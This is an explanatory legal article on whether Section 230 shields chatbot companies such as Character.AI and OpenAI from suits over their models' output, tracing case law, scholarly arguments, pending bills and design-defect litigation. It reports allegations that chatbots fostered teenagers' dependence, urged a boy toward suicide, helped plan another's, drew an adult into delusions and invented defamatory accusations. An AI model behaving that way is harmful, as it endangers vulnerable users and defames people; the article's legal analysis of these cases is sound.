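# Section 230 and Chatbot Output in the Suits Against Character.AI and OpenAI

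## What does Section 230 protect, and which chatbot suits raise it?

Section 230 is a United States federal law that protects online services from lawsuits over information that other people provide. Congress passed it in February 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Because of it, someone defamed on an internet forum can usually sue the person who wrote the post but not the company that runs the forum. Since October 2024, families and individual users have sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over suicides, delusions and other harms that they blame on what the chatbots wrote. Each company's own model generated that text in reply to something a user had typed, so lawyers and judges now have to work out whether Section 230 covers it.

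### The statute and the problem behind it

The most important part of Section 230, headed *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, is subsection (c)(1). It says that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service or software that lets multiple users reach a computer server. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided over the internet.

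Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for the "creation or development" of information. One piece of text can therefore have two content providers, and a service that helped create a statement cannot claim that it is wholly someone else's. Congress did not define "creation or development," and much of the argument over chatbots is about what those words mean.

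Subsection (e)(3) makes Section 230 a defense by barring any state-law claim that is inconsistent with it. Defamation, negligence and product liability are all mainly matters of state law. Congress made exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property, communications privacy and, since 2018, sex trafficking, but not for wrongful-death or product-liability claims as such.

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to two rulings about message boards. As Quartz (2026) recounts, the brokerage Stratton Oakmont sued the online service Prodigy in 1995 over anonymous posts that it called defamatory, and won. The New York court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by deleting some posts to keep its boards clean, and so was liable for every bad post it missed. CompuServe, a rival that did not try to moderate, had beaten the same kind of claim a few years earlier. Moderating therefore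 increased a service's legal risk. Congress wanted services to be able to filter posts without that risk, and it listed this among the law's purposes, along with keeping the internet largely free of regulation.

In *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997), writing for the federal appeals court known as the Fourth Circuit, read the law as doing much more than repealing the Prodigy ruling, though its history allowed that narrower reading. In April 1995 an unknown person posted advertisements on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. At one point Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL repeatedly, then sued it for removing the posts too slowly, refusing to print a retraction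 and failing to screen out new posts.

Zeran lost. Wilkinson held that Section 230 creates "a federal immunity" to any claim that would make a service liable for information originating with a third-party user, including claims over a publisher's ordinary choices, such as whether to post, withdraw or alter something. Zeran had also argued that AOL was liable as a distributor. Under defamation law, distributors such as booksellers, unlike publishers, are liable only once they know or have reason to know of the defamatory material. AOL knew because Zeran had told it, and Congress had written only "publisher" in the statute. Wilkinson answered that a distributor is one type of publisher. He added that if every complaint put a service on notice, it would have to investigate each one quickly, and the safe course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about.

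That reasoning made Section 230 a very strong defense, but it depends on the company standing between an author and a reader. Wilkinson wrote of companies that serve as "intermediaries for other parties' potentially injurious messages," and he stressed that the person who wrote the message would still be accountable. His reasoning is harder to apply to a company whose software composes the message.

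### The three-part test

Courts today often use a more careful reading, which Judge O'Scannlain (2009) set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began coming to her office expecting sex. She asked Yahoo for months to remove the profiles before a director promised to have it done. Barnes sued about two months later.

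O'Scannlain rejected Yahoo's claim that Section 230 gives a general immunity for anything that derives from third-party content. He pointed out that subsection (c)(1) never mentions immunity. On his reading it protects a defendant only where three things are true together:

1. the defendant is a provider or user of an interactive computer service;
2. the plaintiff's claim would treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker;
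3. the information came from another information content provider.

Most of the opinion concerns the second part. O'Scannlain wrote that, whatever a claim is called, a court has to identify the duty the defendant allegedly broke and ask whether it comes from the defendant's "status or conduct" as a publisher or speaker. One of Barnes's claims was that Yahoo had undertaken to remove content and did so negligently. Removing content is something publishers do, so Section 230 barred that claim.

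A plaintiff suing a chatbot company cannot escape Section 230 by relabeling a complaint about publishing as one about negligence (or, presumably, about a defective product). But a claim that rests on some other duty falls outside the statute, even if it involves online text. O'Scannlain also described the protected material as "content generated entirely by third parties," and the word "entirely" makes that description hard for a company to rely on when its own model wrote the reply.

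Judges across the country cite both appeals court decisions, but neither decision binds the Florida federal court or the California state courts where the best-known chatbot suits began. The Supreme Court had never interpreted the provision as of December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Suppose a member of a local forum falsely writes that a certain dentist lost her license for treating patients while drunk, and the dentist sues the company that runs the forum for defamation. The forum lets many users reach a server, so it is an interactive computer service. Defamation makes people liable for publishing false statements, so the claim treats the company as a publisher. The member wrote the post and the company added nothing. All three parts of the test are met, so the claim fails, even if the dentist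 had asked the company to delete the post. She can still sue the member. If an employee of the forum had added the detail about drinking, the company would be partly responsible for creating the statement, and the third part of the test would not be met.

Now suppose that nobody posted anything. A prospective patient asks a chatbot about the dentist, and the chatbot produces the same false sentence.

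The companies probably still meet the first part of the test, because ChatGPT and Character.AI both serve many people from company servers, and the statutory definition also covers providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." The second part depends on the claim. A defamation suit by the dentist plainly treats the company as the publisher or speaker of the sentence. If a family sues because a company built a product without safeguards for children, or gave parents no warning, it is much less clear that the duty has anything to do with publishing.

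The chatbot differs from the forum mainly on the third part, which requires that someone other than the company provided the information. The user typed the question, but the question did not contain the accusation. Millions of people wrote the text on which the company trained its model, but perhaps none of them wrote this sentence. If neither the user nor those writers provided the information, only the company could have. Wilkinson also assumed that the injured person could still sue whoever wrote the post, but if Section 230 protects the company here, the dentist has no forum member to sue instead.

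Users helped create many of Character.AI's chatbots, which the company calls Characters, by entering a name, a description and a "definition," and then shared them. The families dispute how much the users' contribution matters. Megan Garcia, the first parent to sue, alleges that even these custom Characters rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data.

### The suits

Three groups of lawyers recur. The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) is a Seattle firm that Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to bring product-liability claims against social media companies. Tech Justice Law Project, which now goes by Tech Justice Law, is a litigation and advocacy organization under Meetali Jain. Edelson PC is a private law firm. The main private suits are these:

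- *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 22, 2024, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law represent the family. The claims include strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.
- Later family suits over Character.AI. Bergman filed one in Texas, according to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced three more on September 16, 2025, which it filed with the firm McKool Smith in federal courts in Colorado and New York. Those three plead strict liability and negligence.
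- *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 26, 2025, in the California Superior Court for San Francisco. Edelson and Tech Justice Law Project represent the parents; SMVLC does not. The claims are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.
- Seven suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, November 6, 2025, four in the Superior Court for Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. SMVLC and Tech Justice Law Project filed all seven. The claims include wrongful death, product liability, negligence and breaches of consumer protection law.

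Garcia's suit is the oldest. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide. In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out Garcia's allegations, taking them as true, as a judge must at that stage of a case. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14, and according to his mother he was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly with Characters that imitated figures from *Game of Thrones*, and exchanged romantic and sexual messages with them. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after one of them urged him to come home to her.

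Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The two founders had worked on an earlier chatbot model at Google, which later licensed Character.AI's technology. Garcia argues that Section 230 does not apply. The September 2025 suits are similar. One is on behalf of the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado. The families also allege that the Google Play store's rating of the app as safe for 13-year-olds was fraudulent. Mealey's *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots’ Harm To Minors* (2025) reported six known suits over harm to minors from Character.AI by that month. Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle suits of this kind, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

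Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the Raines' allegations. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, began using ChatGPT for homework. They allege that it became his confidant, isolated him from the people close to him and eventually helped him plan his suicide, which they call "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times, that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, and that the company never stopped the conversations.

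If those counts are right, the model mentioned suicide about six times as often as the boy did. That makes it harder to argue that the user supplied the content, although the counts can't establish who was leading the conversation. OpenAI expressed sympathy to the family and said it was reviewing the filing.

The seven suits filed in November 2025 involve adults as well as teenagers. Tech Justice Law Project (2025) named four people who died by suicide, aged 17 to 48, and three adult survivors. Ortutay (2025) reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* that one survivor, Allan Brooks of Ontario, used ChatGPT as a "resource tool" for more than two years. He alleges that it then changed without warning and drew him into delusions. All seven plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, a version of the model. They say OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week before releasing it in May 2024.

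The lawyers' announcement also listed assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter, which are crimes, among the claims in these civil suits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* summarizes a motion that explains why. Four of the suits rely on "negligence per se," a doctrine that lets a plaintiff use the breach of a statute to prove carelessness, and the statutes here come from the California Penal Code. Section 230's exception for criminal law does not apply to these claims, because it covers the enforcement of federal criminal statutes.

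Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four of them in San Francisco and expect these to join the earlier California cases in a single coordinated proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) connects one of the four to the death of a 15-year-old. State attorneys general filed another eight, and Florida had already sued in June.

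Section 230 contains no general exception for suits by states, so OpenAI could raise it in those suits too. But the states' main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. Those assurances were OpenAI's own statements, regardless of who counts as the author of ChatGPT's output.

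## Does a chatbot's own text count as someone else's information?

Most lawyers who have written about this think a chatbot's own text does not count as someone else's information, at least when the model writes something that nobody had written before. The two legislators who wrote Section 230 agree. The other side has a real argument based on court decisions about search engines, and it is stronger for some kinds of output than for others. As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI output, according to *Defamation by chatbot* by the California litigator Krista Baughman (2026).

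### Why the company looks like the author

A chatbot company trains, tunes and runs the model, and the model composes the reply. If that makes the company responsible even "in part" for creating the reply, it fails the third part of the *Barnes* test and has no Section 230 defense. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, predicted in Lawfare in February 2023 that courts would likely reach that conclusion.

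Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, say it does not protect content that chatbots generate. Wyden and Cox (2023) said that applications such as ChatGPT, "by definition, create content." Cox, a former Republican congressman, had already discussed a case in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn’t protect AI chatbots* (2023). ChatGPT had falsely accused a law professor of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article as evidence. Section 230 "clearly would not protect that," Cox said. Wyden, now a Democratic senator, took the same view of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after users got it to produce sexualized images of women and children. He told Gizmodo, for *Section 230 Doesn’t Cover Elon Musk’s Ass*, that chatbots have no protection "for content they generate."

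These statements carry limited legal weight because courts interpret the text Congress passed in 1996 and usually discount what sponsors say about it decades later. But neither man is hostile to Section 230. Wyden still defends it against repeal, and Cox was a director of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, when he wrote the 2023 article.

In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the plaintiffs wanted to hold Google liable for terrorist videos that YouTube had recommended. At oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Neil Gorsuch restated what he took to be their argument. He noted that Section 230's definitions cover software that picks, chooses, analyzes or digests content, as search engines typically do. Artificial intelligence, he said, "generates poetry, it generates polemics today," and such content goes beyond that list and "is not protected." He then said "let's assume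 that's right," and the Court later disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230. His remark is therefore not a ruling, though it does suggest how a judge might read the statute to separate protected from unprotected content. It might also help the companies a little, because a faithful summary is arguably a way of "digesting" content.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, gave the fullest early version of the argument in his 2023 article "Large Libel Models?", which he serialized on The Volokh Conspiracy in posts such as *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He answered the objection that a model only recombines other people's words by pointing out that people do that too. Courts have protected bloggers who repost a defamatory passage from elsewhere on the internet, but a blogger who built a new accusation by taking each word from a different web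 page would be responsible for it. Volokh applied the same rule to AI companies. He was writing only about libel, and he allowed that a model might still qualify for protection when it accurately restates its sources.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, applied the point to the Raines' suit. He told the Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output" (*OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*, 2025). Read literally, that reason is incomplete, because the statute protects companies that publish other people's material. Calo's conclusion depends on the output being OpenAI's own.

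### Roommates.com and material contribution

Websites are rarely sued over posts they wrote themselves, so most of the case law is about services that did something to a user's content. Courts have had to decide how much a service can do to that content before the service becomes a co-author. Chief Judge Kozinski gave the leading answer in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), writing for an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit.

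Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one. Before searching or posting, subscribers had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their preferences about roommates on the same points. They chose most answers from drop-down menus. The site displayed the answers on profile pages and used them to decide which listings each person saw. Subscribers could also write in an open "Additional Comments" box. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination.

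Kozinski considered each of the site's functions separately. Section 230 did not protect the company for asking the questions, because it had written them. Subscribers supplied the answers, but the company had helped to develop them by requiring them and writing the options. Its search and email systems were also unprotected, because they steered people using the same criteria. The company kept its protection for whatever subscribers typed in the comments box, because it had not asked for anything discriminatory there.

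Kozinski explained the difference by defining "development" of content as "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness." A broader definition, "augmenting the content generally," would have made every search engine a developer and left Section 230 protecting almost nobody. A court applying Kozinski's test identifies the feature that makes the content unlawful and asks who is responsible for that feature.

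Kozinski's definition of "development" helps the plaintiffs in chatbot cases when a model invents an accusation, because the accusation is the unlawful part and no one outside the company supplied it. The definition also covers only "development," while the statute removes protection for "creation" as well, so a judge who finds that the company created the reply may not need to ask whether it also helped to develop it.

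The test fits the suicide cases less neatly. A false accusation is unlawful because of its content, but an affectionate message from a chatbot usually isn't unlawful in itself. The families say the harm came from months of such messages and from how the companies built the products. That is one reason their lawyers rely on design claims.

### The argument for protection

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known case for the companies in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that because ChatGPT predicts a plausible continuation of a text from patterns in what other people have written, it works much like a search engine or an autocomplete feature, and courts have protected both.

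Her main precedent was *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, from the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court. A man searched for his name on Google and found an entry that seemed to connect him with a case of indecency with a child, though he had not been involved in one. Google's software had produced the entry by automatically excerpting other people's text, but the court still held that Section 230 barred his suit. Two federal trial courts have also protected search engines whose autocomplete suggestions paired a plaintiff's name with unwelcome terms. They reasoned that the suggestions showed only that other users and websites had already connected the two.

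So a company can keep its protection even when its automated processing produces a harmful result. This is hard to extend to chatbots because the words in Google's results had come from other people, and Google had changed little more than the spacing and the font. A model can write a sentence that appears nowhere in its training data. Under Kozinski's test, a company isn't protected if third parties supplied the individual words but not the accusation.

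Miers also pointed to the user's role. ChatGPT writes nothing until someone prompts it, and she compared the prompt box to the open comments box on Roommates.com. Replying to a reader below the article, she called this the strongest argument for protection and said the remixing argument "isn't the strongest."

The comparison stops holding once the user presses enter, because Roommates.com displayed what its subscribers had typed in the box, whereas ChatGPT answers with text of its own. Roommates.com also argued that its subscribers were responsible for their profiles because they took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that pushing the last button before a film appears on the screen does not make a projectionist its sole producer. He called each profile a "collaborative effort" and held that a user and a company can both be content providers for the same text. So even if a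 prompt makes the user a co-author of the answer, the company may be one too.

Another argument is that a neutral tool does not become an author. Courts have protected recommendation algorithms that match content to users by criteria that apply to any subject, and some scholars say that predicting the next word is equally neutral, since the same process produces recipes and libels. The cases that established this idea, however, involved algorithms that sorted or displayed existing material. Ryan (2024) notes in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* that Facebook won such a case in 2019 partly because its algorithms had left users' posts "materially unaltered." Neutrality may show that a company did not mean to produce a libel, but it doesn't make someone else the author. The Congressional Research Service points out that a court could deny protection without asking whether the tool was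 neutral if it found that the company had created the output.

The policy argument is stronger. Miers warned that small developers could not afford the lawsuits that Section 230 usually stops early, and that malicious users might bait a chatbot into writing something unlawful and then sue. Perault thought the companies would probably lose on the text of the law, but he also expected them to limit or withdraw useful products if they had no protection. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh wrote that perhaps the best argument for immunity from libel suits was that a chatbot's answer can be a valuable starting point for research. These are good reasons for Congress to consider some kind of protection, but weaker reasons for a judge to find that words came from "another" provider when they did not.

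Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. She told Reason, for *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots do more than remix third-party content and that their output expresses "the developers' own editorial framing." She concluded that the companies are at least partial creators of that output and fall outside Section 230. She thinks generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

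### Would protection leave anyone to sue?

Volokh objected that protecting a chatbot company would "completely cut off any recourse" for someone it libels, since there is no other author to sue. Baughman makes the same objection and adds that readers are likely to trust a false accusation under Google's or OpenAI's name.

Defenders of protection could answer that some victims already can't recover damages from the author. Ken Zeran never found out who had posted the advertisements about him, and he still lost his suit against AOL. Volokh concedes that authors can be anonymous, abroad or broke. But in those cases an author existed, and Congress could assume that the law would hold him responsible. When a chatbot invents an accusation, there may be no such person.

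Another reply, from Miers's early argument, is that the injured person can sue the user who wrote the prompt. That makes sense when someone deliberately gets a chatbot to write lies about a neighbor, but it makes little sense when the user asked an innocent question. It makes even less sense in most of the suits over suicides, where the user was the person who died and his parents are the ones suing. Calling the chatbot itself the other content provider wouldn't help either, because the dentist in the earlier example cannot collect damages from software.

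### Deciding case by case

Several writers think the answer depends on how a chatbot produces its text. Some scholars quoted by the Congressional Research Service place chatbots on a spectrum from a "retrieval search engine," which Section 230 is more likely to cover, to a "creative engine," which it is less likely to cover. In *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham Law School says that immunity often survives when a model pulls quotations or snippets, but that a newly generated, personalized reply looks more like "authored speech."

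Graham Ryan, a litigator, writes that a court might examine how the company prepared its data and tuned the model, whether the output came straight from a source, what the user asked for, and whether the user "jailbroke" the model by tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, accepts that a model can materially contribute to unlawful speech but expects this only in narrow cases. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* calls the law ambiguous and would prefer that Congress legislate against specific harms, such as deepfakes.

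*Roommates.com* requires courts to look at each output separately. That could be expensive. Much of Section 230's value to a company is that it can end a suit early, but a judge may not be able to tell where a sentence came from until the company has handed over evidence about its model.

### Four outputs

Suppose a web page falsely says that the dentist lost her license for treating patients while drunk, and a chatbot quotes the sentence exactly and links to the page. Section 230 probably protects the chatbot's company, as it does a search engine that shows a snippet, because her defamation claim treats the company as the publisher of an accusation someone else wrote. She can still sue the author of the page. If the chatbot added that the story was well documented, the company would find that addition harder to defend.

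Section 230 probably does not apply when a chatbot's summary adds a defamatory error to its source. Suppose a web page says that the licensing board investigated a dentist and cleared her, but the chatbot's summary says that the board found her guilty. Most of the information came from the page, but the defamatory part did not. Judge Kozinski gave a very similar example in *Roommates.com*, in which a site operator deletes the word "not" from a user's message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art. The operator loses protection because the edit created the libel. The company could cite *O'Kroley*, where automated excerpting also left a false impression, but the software in that case had not reversed what the source said.

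The companies' case for Section 230 protection is weakest when the chatbot invents the accusation, as it did with the dentist's drinking in the earlier example, because no one else supplied it. Baughman describes a real suit of this sort, in which a Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overview told customers the state attorney general had sued the solar company, and cited sources that did not say so. A chatbot company's position improves if the user asked for a fake news report about a drunken dentist, since the user then supplied the accusation. Miers says it is hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. That could be a good defense on fault even if Section 230 did not apply.

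**A role-play reply on Character.AI.** One user creates a Character, naming it and describing it as a jealous girlfriend. Another user, a teenager, chats with it for weeks. When he says he has to go to school, the Character tells him to stay with her instead. This reply is the most difficult of the four because two people outside the company contributed to it. The name and description are third-party content, and Section 230 would probably protect the company for hosting them. But the company's model composed the reply from the description and the conversation, so the company is probably at least partly responsible for it. The company would have a better argument if the description itself contained the harmful element, such as an instruction to keep the user from leaving. A court would then have to decide whether the model merely carried out the instruction or added something material. If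 the Character has only a name and a harmless description, much less of the reply can be attributed to its creator.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act* (2023) in June 2023. According to Axios' *First look* (2023), the bill would add a clause that "strips immunity from AI companies" in civil claims and criminal prosecutions involving the use or provision of generative AI. Section 230 already exempts federal criminal law, so the criminal part would mainly affect state charges. Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked the bill.

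Nolan says the bill aims to "clarify" that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate. Its official title includes the words "waive immunity," which implies that there is some immunity to waive. Both descriptions can be right, depending on the output. If Section 230 never covered invented accusations, the bill would only confirm this. But claims over a chatbot's verbatim quotations also involve generative AI, so the bill could take away protection that companies probably have now against those claims. *Reason* opposes a blanket exclusion partly because responsibility varies so much from case to case.

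The wording could matter in court even though the bill failed. A company might argue that senators would not have tried to remove an immunity that did not exist. Plaintiffs can answer that legislators often act to settle a doubt, and that a bill Congress never passed is weak evidence of what a 1996 law means. Carson (2026), who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the plaintiffs' view in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*. He told a Senate committee that the statute already excludes a model's own output, but he wanted Congress to confirm this before courts stretched the law as he believes they did in *Zeran*. He accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that only hosts what users made with AI tools. In *Wyden remains in support of Section 230* (2026), Wyden told KLCC that he thinks the law does not cover generative tools but would like its coverage clarified.

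Carson urged the senators to pass legislation from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin that he said would settle the point. The two senators also sponsor the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product-liability claim for harm caused by AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A new federal claim would not automatically be exempt from Section 230. The housing claim against Roommates.com was also federal, and the court still had to decide whether the company had immunity.

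Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham have proposed a much broader bill, the Sunset Section 230 Act, which would repeal the whole section two years after enactment, according to Senator Durbin's office in *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). Repeal would remove the defense for both forums and chatbots. Senators of both parties largely rejected repeal at a March 2026 hearing, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*. A California Assembly analysis from mid-2026 still listed the proposal as pending. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

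## Why did the Social Media Victims Law Center plead defective design?

The Social Media Victims Law Center (SMVLC) built its practice on design claims because they offered a way around Section 230 in suits against social media companies, as its founder, Matthew Bergman, has openly said. He has said less about why the firm used the same theory against chatbot companies, whose own models generate the text and whose Section 230 defense is already weaker.

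### The speed filter

The theory comes from *Lemmon v. Snap*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2021. Snapchat, a messaging app for photos and videos, had a "Speed Filter" that printed a user's speed on a picture. Its maker, Snap, also gave users trophies and other rewards for what they sent, without explaining exactly how to earn them. Many users believed that a picture showing 100 miles per hour would earn one. In May 2017, two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died when their car ran off the road at more than 100 miles per hour. One of them had been using the filter shortly before the crash.

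Parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. Applying the second part of the *Barnes* test, it held that the parents were suing Snap as a product designer. A manufacturer has a duty not to design something unreasonably dangerous, whereas a publisher reviews material, edits it and decides whether to print it. Snap could have met its duty as a designer "without altering the content that Snapchat's users generate," for instance by removing the filter.

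The claim also fell outside the third part of the test because it did not depend on a third party's post. Snap had made both the filter and the reward system, and the danger came from driving fast enough to take the picture, whether or not anyone ever saw it. A Georgia appeals court had reasoned the same way in 2018, in a suit over another crash involving the filter.

In *Lemmon*, the court decided only that Section 230 did not bar the claim. It did not rule that Snapchat was defective, or that an app counts as a "product" under product-liability law.

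### Bergman's "very narrow legal theory"

Bergman had spent 25 years representing people made ill by toxic exposures at work. He had begun his career as a clerk to Judge O'Scannlain, who later wrote *Barnes*. In *Prepared Written Testimony of Matthew Bergman* (2026), he told a Senate committee that leaked Facebook documents turned his attention to social media in the fall of 2021. By then, Section 230 had defeated nearly every attempt to sue the companies. After reading *Lemmon*, he and his colleagues worked out "a very narrow legal theory" that might let some parents' cases go ahead. He founded SMVLC in November 2021.

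Bergman (2023) set out the theory at length in a law review article, *Assaulting the Citadel of Section 230 Immunity*. He compared Section 230 with privity, an old rule that let people sue a manufacturer over a defective product only if they had a contract with it. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English court rejected the claim of a coachman lamed when a defective mail coach broke down, because he had not bought the coach. One of the judges predicted "the most absurd and outrageous consequences" if people in his position could sue. American courts followed the rule for about 70 years.

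The rule that a manufacturer was liable only to its direct buyers began to collapse in 1916 with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* A motorist was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick gave way, and Buick argued that it wasn't liable because he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer who can foresee that other people will use its product must make it carefully, even if it has no contract with them. From 1960 courts went further and adopted strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defect without proof that it was careless. Bergman took his title from "The Assault Upon the Citadel," an influential 1960 article by the legal scholar William Prosser.

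Bergman argues that privity and Section 230 each protected a young industry by leaving injured people to bear the cost. He reasons that a company knows far more about the hazards of its product than its users do, and that making it pay gives it a reason to design something safer. In a later interview with Children and Screens, an organization concerned with children's media use, he gave the example of a carmaker that could save $50 million a year with bad brakes but will still fit good ones if the lawsuits would cost it more.

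One weakness of the analogy is that judges created the privity rule and so could abandon it, but Congress wrote Section 230. Bergman answers that courts stretched the statute well beyond its words and can return to them. That is a fair argument to make to the Supreme Court, but a trial judge has to follow higher courts' precedents even if they stretched the law. Bergman hoped the Supreme Court would narrow Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but it did not.

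In the last part of the article, Bergman argues that social media platforms are products, because courts treat mass-market software as goods in commercial law and the companies call their platforms products. He then describes how lawyers were using *Lemmon*. Since January 2022, they had filed more than 100 suits alleging defective design and failure to warn. In all of them, the plaintiffs gave up any claim that depended on a platform being a publisher of other people's content.

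He also reported a serious defeat in the Texas Supreme Court in 2021. Three girls had sued Facebook, saying that sex traffickers had reached them through Facebook or Instagram. The court let their claims under a human-trafficking statute proceed but held that Section 230 barred their product-liability claims, because those were based on Facebook's alleged failure to protect them from other users.

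### What happened in the social media cases

When Senator Ed Markey asked in March 2026 how the firm got around Section 230, Bergman said it was "avoiding dismissal sometimes, not other times," according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Matthew P. Bergman Gives Testimony on Section 230 Reform to Senate Committee* (2026). The rulings have gone both ways, as he said.

The Fourth Circuit, which had decided *Zeran*, rejected a design theory in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025). The plaintiff, whose father was murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing the gunman. According to Bergman, who criticizes the decision, the court found her product-liability and negligence claims "inextricably intertwined" with Facebook's role as a publisher. It reasoned that a newspaper is still a publisher even if it arranges its content to keep people reading.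 Unlike in *Lemmon*, the alleged harm came through extremist material that other people had written.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California suits in Los Angeles, gave the plaintiffs a mixed result in October 2023. She dismissed their product-liability claims, reasoning that social media platforms are not tangible and that a design's risks and benefits are difficult to weigh when the platform's purpose is hard to define. The algorithms also give each user a different experience, so she thought it more accurate to describe the companies' actions as a course of conduct toward their users.

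But Kuhl let the negligence claim go ahead, and on Section 230 she largely followed *Lemmon*. The plaintiffs alleged that endless scrolling, automatic play and late-night notifications addicted children regardless of which posts they saw. A company could change those features without taking down any posts. Kuhl accepted that a jury might blame the posts instead, but at that stage she had to take the allegations as true, and under California procedure a claim survives if any version of it is valid.

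In June 2024, however, she held that Section 230 barred school districts from suing over property damage they attributed to "challenge" videos on TikTok, because students had allegedly copied the videos.

In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers assessed the alleged defects individually in November 2023. She let claims over weak age checks and parental controls proceed, but held that Section 230 protected the companies' choice to offer an endless feed. Kuhl had allowed a claim over much the same feature. Judges who accept the design theory can disagree about which features count as design.

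A young woman known as K.G.M., who started using YouTube at nine and later joined Instagram, brought the first of the Los Angeles cases to reach a jury. Meta asked Kuhl to end the case before trial, arguing that infinite scroll had merely led K.G.M. to content. Kuhl refused in a November 2025 order (Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2025). K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll itself harmed her, and Kuhl let the jury decide what had caused her injuries.

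In March 2026 the jury found against Meta and YouTube. Bergman, who was on K.G.M.'s legal team, told Children and Screens that the jurors found both companies' conduct malicious. He said the defense had mostly blamed her mother and her difficult childhood. The verdict showed that a design case could persuade a jury, but only the appeals courts can settle whether Kuhl read Section 230 correctly.

### Is it a claim about content under another name?

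Eric Goldman, a law professor who has written about Section 230, thinks Kuhl was wrong. In *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* (2024), he argues that if users are addicted to anything, it is to other people. A Snapchat "streak," for instance, counts the days two users have kept up an exchange, so it could not exist without their messages. He concedes that perhaps no single post caused the addiction, but says that if the posts caused it collectively, the plaintiffs are still trying to hold the company liable for third-party content.

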